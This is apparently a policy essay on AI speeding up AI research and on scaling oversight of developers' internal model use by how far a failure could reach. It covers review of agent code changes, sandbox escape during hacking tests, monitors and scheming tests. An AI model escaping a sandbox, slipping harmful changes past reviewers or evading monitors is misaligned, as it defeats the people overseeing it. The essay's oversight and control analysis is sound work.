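The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, as well as records of computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

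The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

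If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because of better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that to four without computing power growing any faster, better methods have to contribute three.

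Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing for experiments takes nine (three squared) times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. These figures are rough, but they suggest a developer would give up a great deal by leaving its newest model idle.

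Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic said in its amended filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current models. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed it.

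Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

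Both accounts could be true, since the companies may use their models differently and they measure progress with different indexes. METR's finding deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, because outsiders reached it after seeing internal data. But it covers only one company, and readers cannot check the redacted evidence.

### Scrutiny based on how far a failure could reach

In the best version of the idea, oversight would depend on how far a failure could spread rather than where a developer uses the model. The developer would first list what the model can access, including networks, passwords, other people's data, and any code or tests that shape a later model. It would then assume that one barrier fails and work out what the model could reach with its actual abilities. A barrier that would stop a weak model might not stop one that can find unknown flaws in software.

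The developer would next ask who would bear the loss from a failure, and whether that party could trace it and recover the money. The answers would determine how much checking the work needs.

| If a failure could reach | Before the work starts | While the work runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own property | Staff record what the model can touch | An outside evaluator inspects a sample of the records |
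| Outsiders who could trace the loss and recover it in full | A reviewer from outside the project approves the work | The developer monitors it and promptly tells anyone harmed |
| Outsiders who could not trace the loss, or whom the developer could not repay | An outside evaluator tests the barriers and can refuse permission | Someone on duty watches the work and can stop it |

A developer would have to repeat the exercise whenever the model, its access or its task changed. As with laboratories and rocket launches, lighter scrutiny would depend on containment that someone else can check, not on the owner's confidence.

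### Applying the rule to three uses

Suppose an engineer copies two million lines of error logs onto a machine with no network connection and asks an agent to sort them. The agent could delete the copies or sort them badly, and the company would lose a day's work. If the logs contain no customer data and people read the results, the engineer can write this down and begin without anyone's permission. The engineer has to reassess the risk if the results go to a second agent with internet access, because text in the sorted logs might lead that agent to do something harmful. The possible harm then extends to anything the second agent can access.

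Agents that edit the next model's training code need much closer scrutiny, even if they also work without internet access, because a flaw could reach everyone who later uses the new model. People could not read every change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If agents made 8,000 changes a month and a careful review of each took 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 2,700 hours a month, the full-time work of about 17 people.

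If only 5% of the changes affect how the new model's answers are graded, what data it learns from or how the company tests its safety, one person could review those 400 in about a month. Reviewing 400 changes chosen at random would take just as long, but if there were one harmful change, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including it. An outside evaluator could plant harmless errors to see whether the reviewers find them, and check that the company can trace each change to the agent that made it, without having to read the code. The company should also test the finished model before using it to build another, since a harmful change could be hidden somewhere the reviewers did not look.

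A hacking test with reduced safeguards belongs in the same category. The developer runs it for its own information, but the model's task is to break through barriers, and its filters are not set to block anything. If the model gets out of the sandbox, it can break into any computer with a weakness it knows how to exploit. Before such a test, people who did not build the sandbox should try to break out of it. During the test, the filters can still serve as alarms, and the person on duty should have the authority to end it without asking anyone.

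*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends similar measures for highly advanced models. Companies would test for scheming before using a model internally, decide which employees may use it and for what, and set up a board and a separate team to oversee its use. They would also tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do. The primer bases these measures on how capable a model is, while a reach-based rule would require very few of them for the log-sorting machine.

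### Can developers classify their own work?

The developer knows what its model can touch, so it has to classify each use first. It also has a reason to choose the least demanding category. Anthropic's risk reports show how this can go wrong even at a company that invites outsiders to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

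In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems such as its sample size. These reviews are evidence that companies make doubtful classifications and that an outsider with good access can notice them.

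Inspecting a sample of records would catch some mistakes. If a developer has put 200 uses in the lowest category and 20 do not belong there, an evaluator who picks ten at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one use is misplaced, the chance is 5%, and that one could be the most dangerous. Evaluators therefore also need to be able to search for uses themselves, for example by listing every agent with internet access or permission to change training code. Doubtful cases should go in the stricter category until the developer shows that they don't belong there, as in European biology laboratories.

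### What the checks would cost

Critics of the rule might object that nearly every internal use affects outsiders, since research code ends up in products and most office computers are on a network. If every use counts as external, the rule doesn't reduce the number of inspectors needed. A partial answer is that a developer can limit its work's effect on outsiders by disconnecting a machine, removing customers' data or taking away a password. The prospect of lighter scrutiny gives it a reason to do so.

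But the objection is largely right about the most valuable research. A frontier developer uses its best models to write training code because it wants them to affect later models. Isolating that work would defeat its purpose, so lighter scrutiny would mostly apply to routine tasks. The rule would also become useless if it counted every contribution to faster progress as reach, because even the log-sorting agent frees an engineer to work on the next model. It is more practical to deal with the harm from faster progress separately than to count it when classifying individual uses.

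Checks could also delay research that protects outsiders. To test whether a monitor can catch a dangerous model, a team has to run one. If it runs 40 such tests a year and each waits five days for approval, the waits total 200 days. Outsiders receive much of the benefit of this research without paying for it, so the developer may already do too little of it, and delays would make it more expensive. An evaluator could approve a test environment once and let the team reuse it until the model or its access changed. Exempting all safety research would go too far, since the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test of dangerous abilities.

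A developer's own losses may already make it careful, but only if it considers a failure likely enough. Take the earlier invented case in which a break-in costs outsiders $13 million and the developer $7 million, and suppose that an independent check of whether the sandbox can be escaped costs $50,000 and halves the chance of a break-in. If the chance is 4%, the check saves the developer an expected $140,000, so the developer gains by paying for it. If the chance is 1%, the check saves the developer an expected $35,000, so the developer gains by skipping it, even though the check would save the developer and outsiders an expected $100,000 in total. A developer that wrongly believes the chance is 1% will also skip the check.

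Anthropic delayed the initial, most general stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed more staff for security work and helped the company repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Concern for its interests, reputation or principles can therefore lead a company to take more care before it has a disaster of its own. But even at a developer that presents itself as unusually cautious, those motives had not been enough to get the weaknesses fixed earlier.

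### Capability, company or a waiting period

Governments could instead decide how closely to check internal work based on the model's capabilities or the company that owns it. They could also require a delay before a new model helps build the next one. The table compares how each approach would treat the three uses, assuming a new frontier model at a large company.

| Basis for scrutiny | Sorting logs on an isolated machine | Editing the next model's training code | Hacking test with safeguards reduced |
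|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of a failure | A written record | Close outside scrutiny | Close outside scrutiny |
| Capability | Close scrutiny | Close scrutiny | Close scrutiny |
| Company | Same rules as its other work | Same rules as its other work | Same rules as its other work |
| Waiting period | Probably allowed at once | Forbidden until the wait ends | Allowed at once |

A rule based on capability is harder to evade than one based on reach, meaning what a model can access, because outsiders can test a model but may not know what each of its copies can access. It also covers dangers that nobody predicted when classifying the work. Its main drawback is that it treats a powerful model on an isolated machine like the same model on the internet, which gives the developer no reward for isolating it. It could also miss a weak monitoring model whose failure would let a stronger one escape. Overseers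 could combine the two rules by using capability to choose which models to examine and reach to decide how closely to examine them.

Checking the whole company makes most sense for things that no single use determines, such as whether staff can report problems and whether the company is secure against theft. It also suits measuring how much agents speed up progress. A hundred agents might each save an engineer a few hours, and none would look worth inspecting, but METR could study their combined effect through Anthropic's overall rate of improvement. However, a rule based on a company's revenue would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

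Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI development but wants laws that would slow it enough to manage the risks. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train or internally use a new frontier model, and a government could block the training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would also keep liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, and would not let compliance with the new rules protect them from lawsuits. That last position is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposal to offer developers protection in exchange for certification.

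Amodei's waiting period would directly address faster progress. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without people understanding what is happening. Every developer would have to wait, whether or not anyone could calculate the harm to outsiders or name a victim.

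*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
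|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company can continue its research during the delay. Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer. He is also more hopeful than Amodei about limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

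Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times links the gap between this version and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors, although Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the offer as badly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude once rapid self-improvement begins, and six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. A company that waited much longer alone could lose its lead without slowing its rivals, which is a strong reason to legally require every company to wait.

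The words "significantly more capable" could leave a loophole. Five successive improvements of 5% compound to about 28%, but a developer might argue that none of them was significant. To close it, an agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait. The wait would also do little about other dangers unless evaluators used the time to test the model, since a thief could steal the weights on the first day. It would probably not have delayed the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was measuring its models' capabilities, not using them to build better models.
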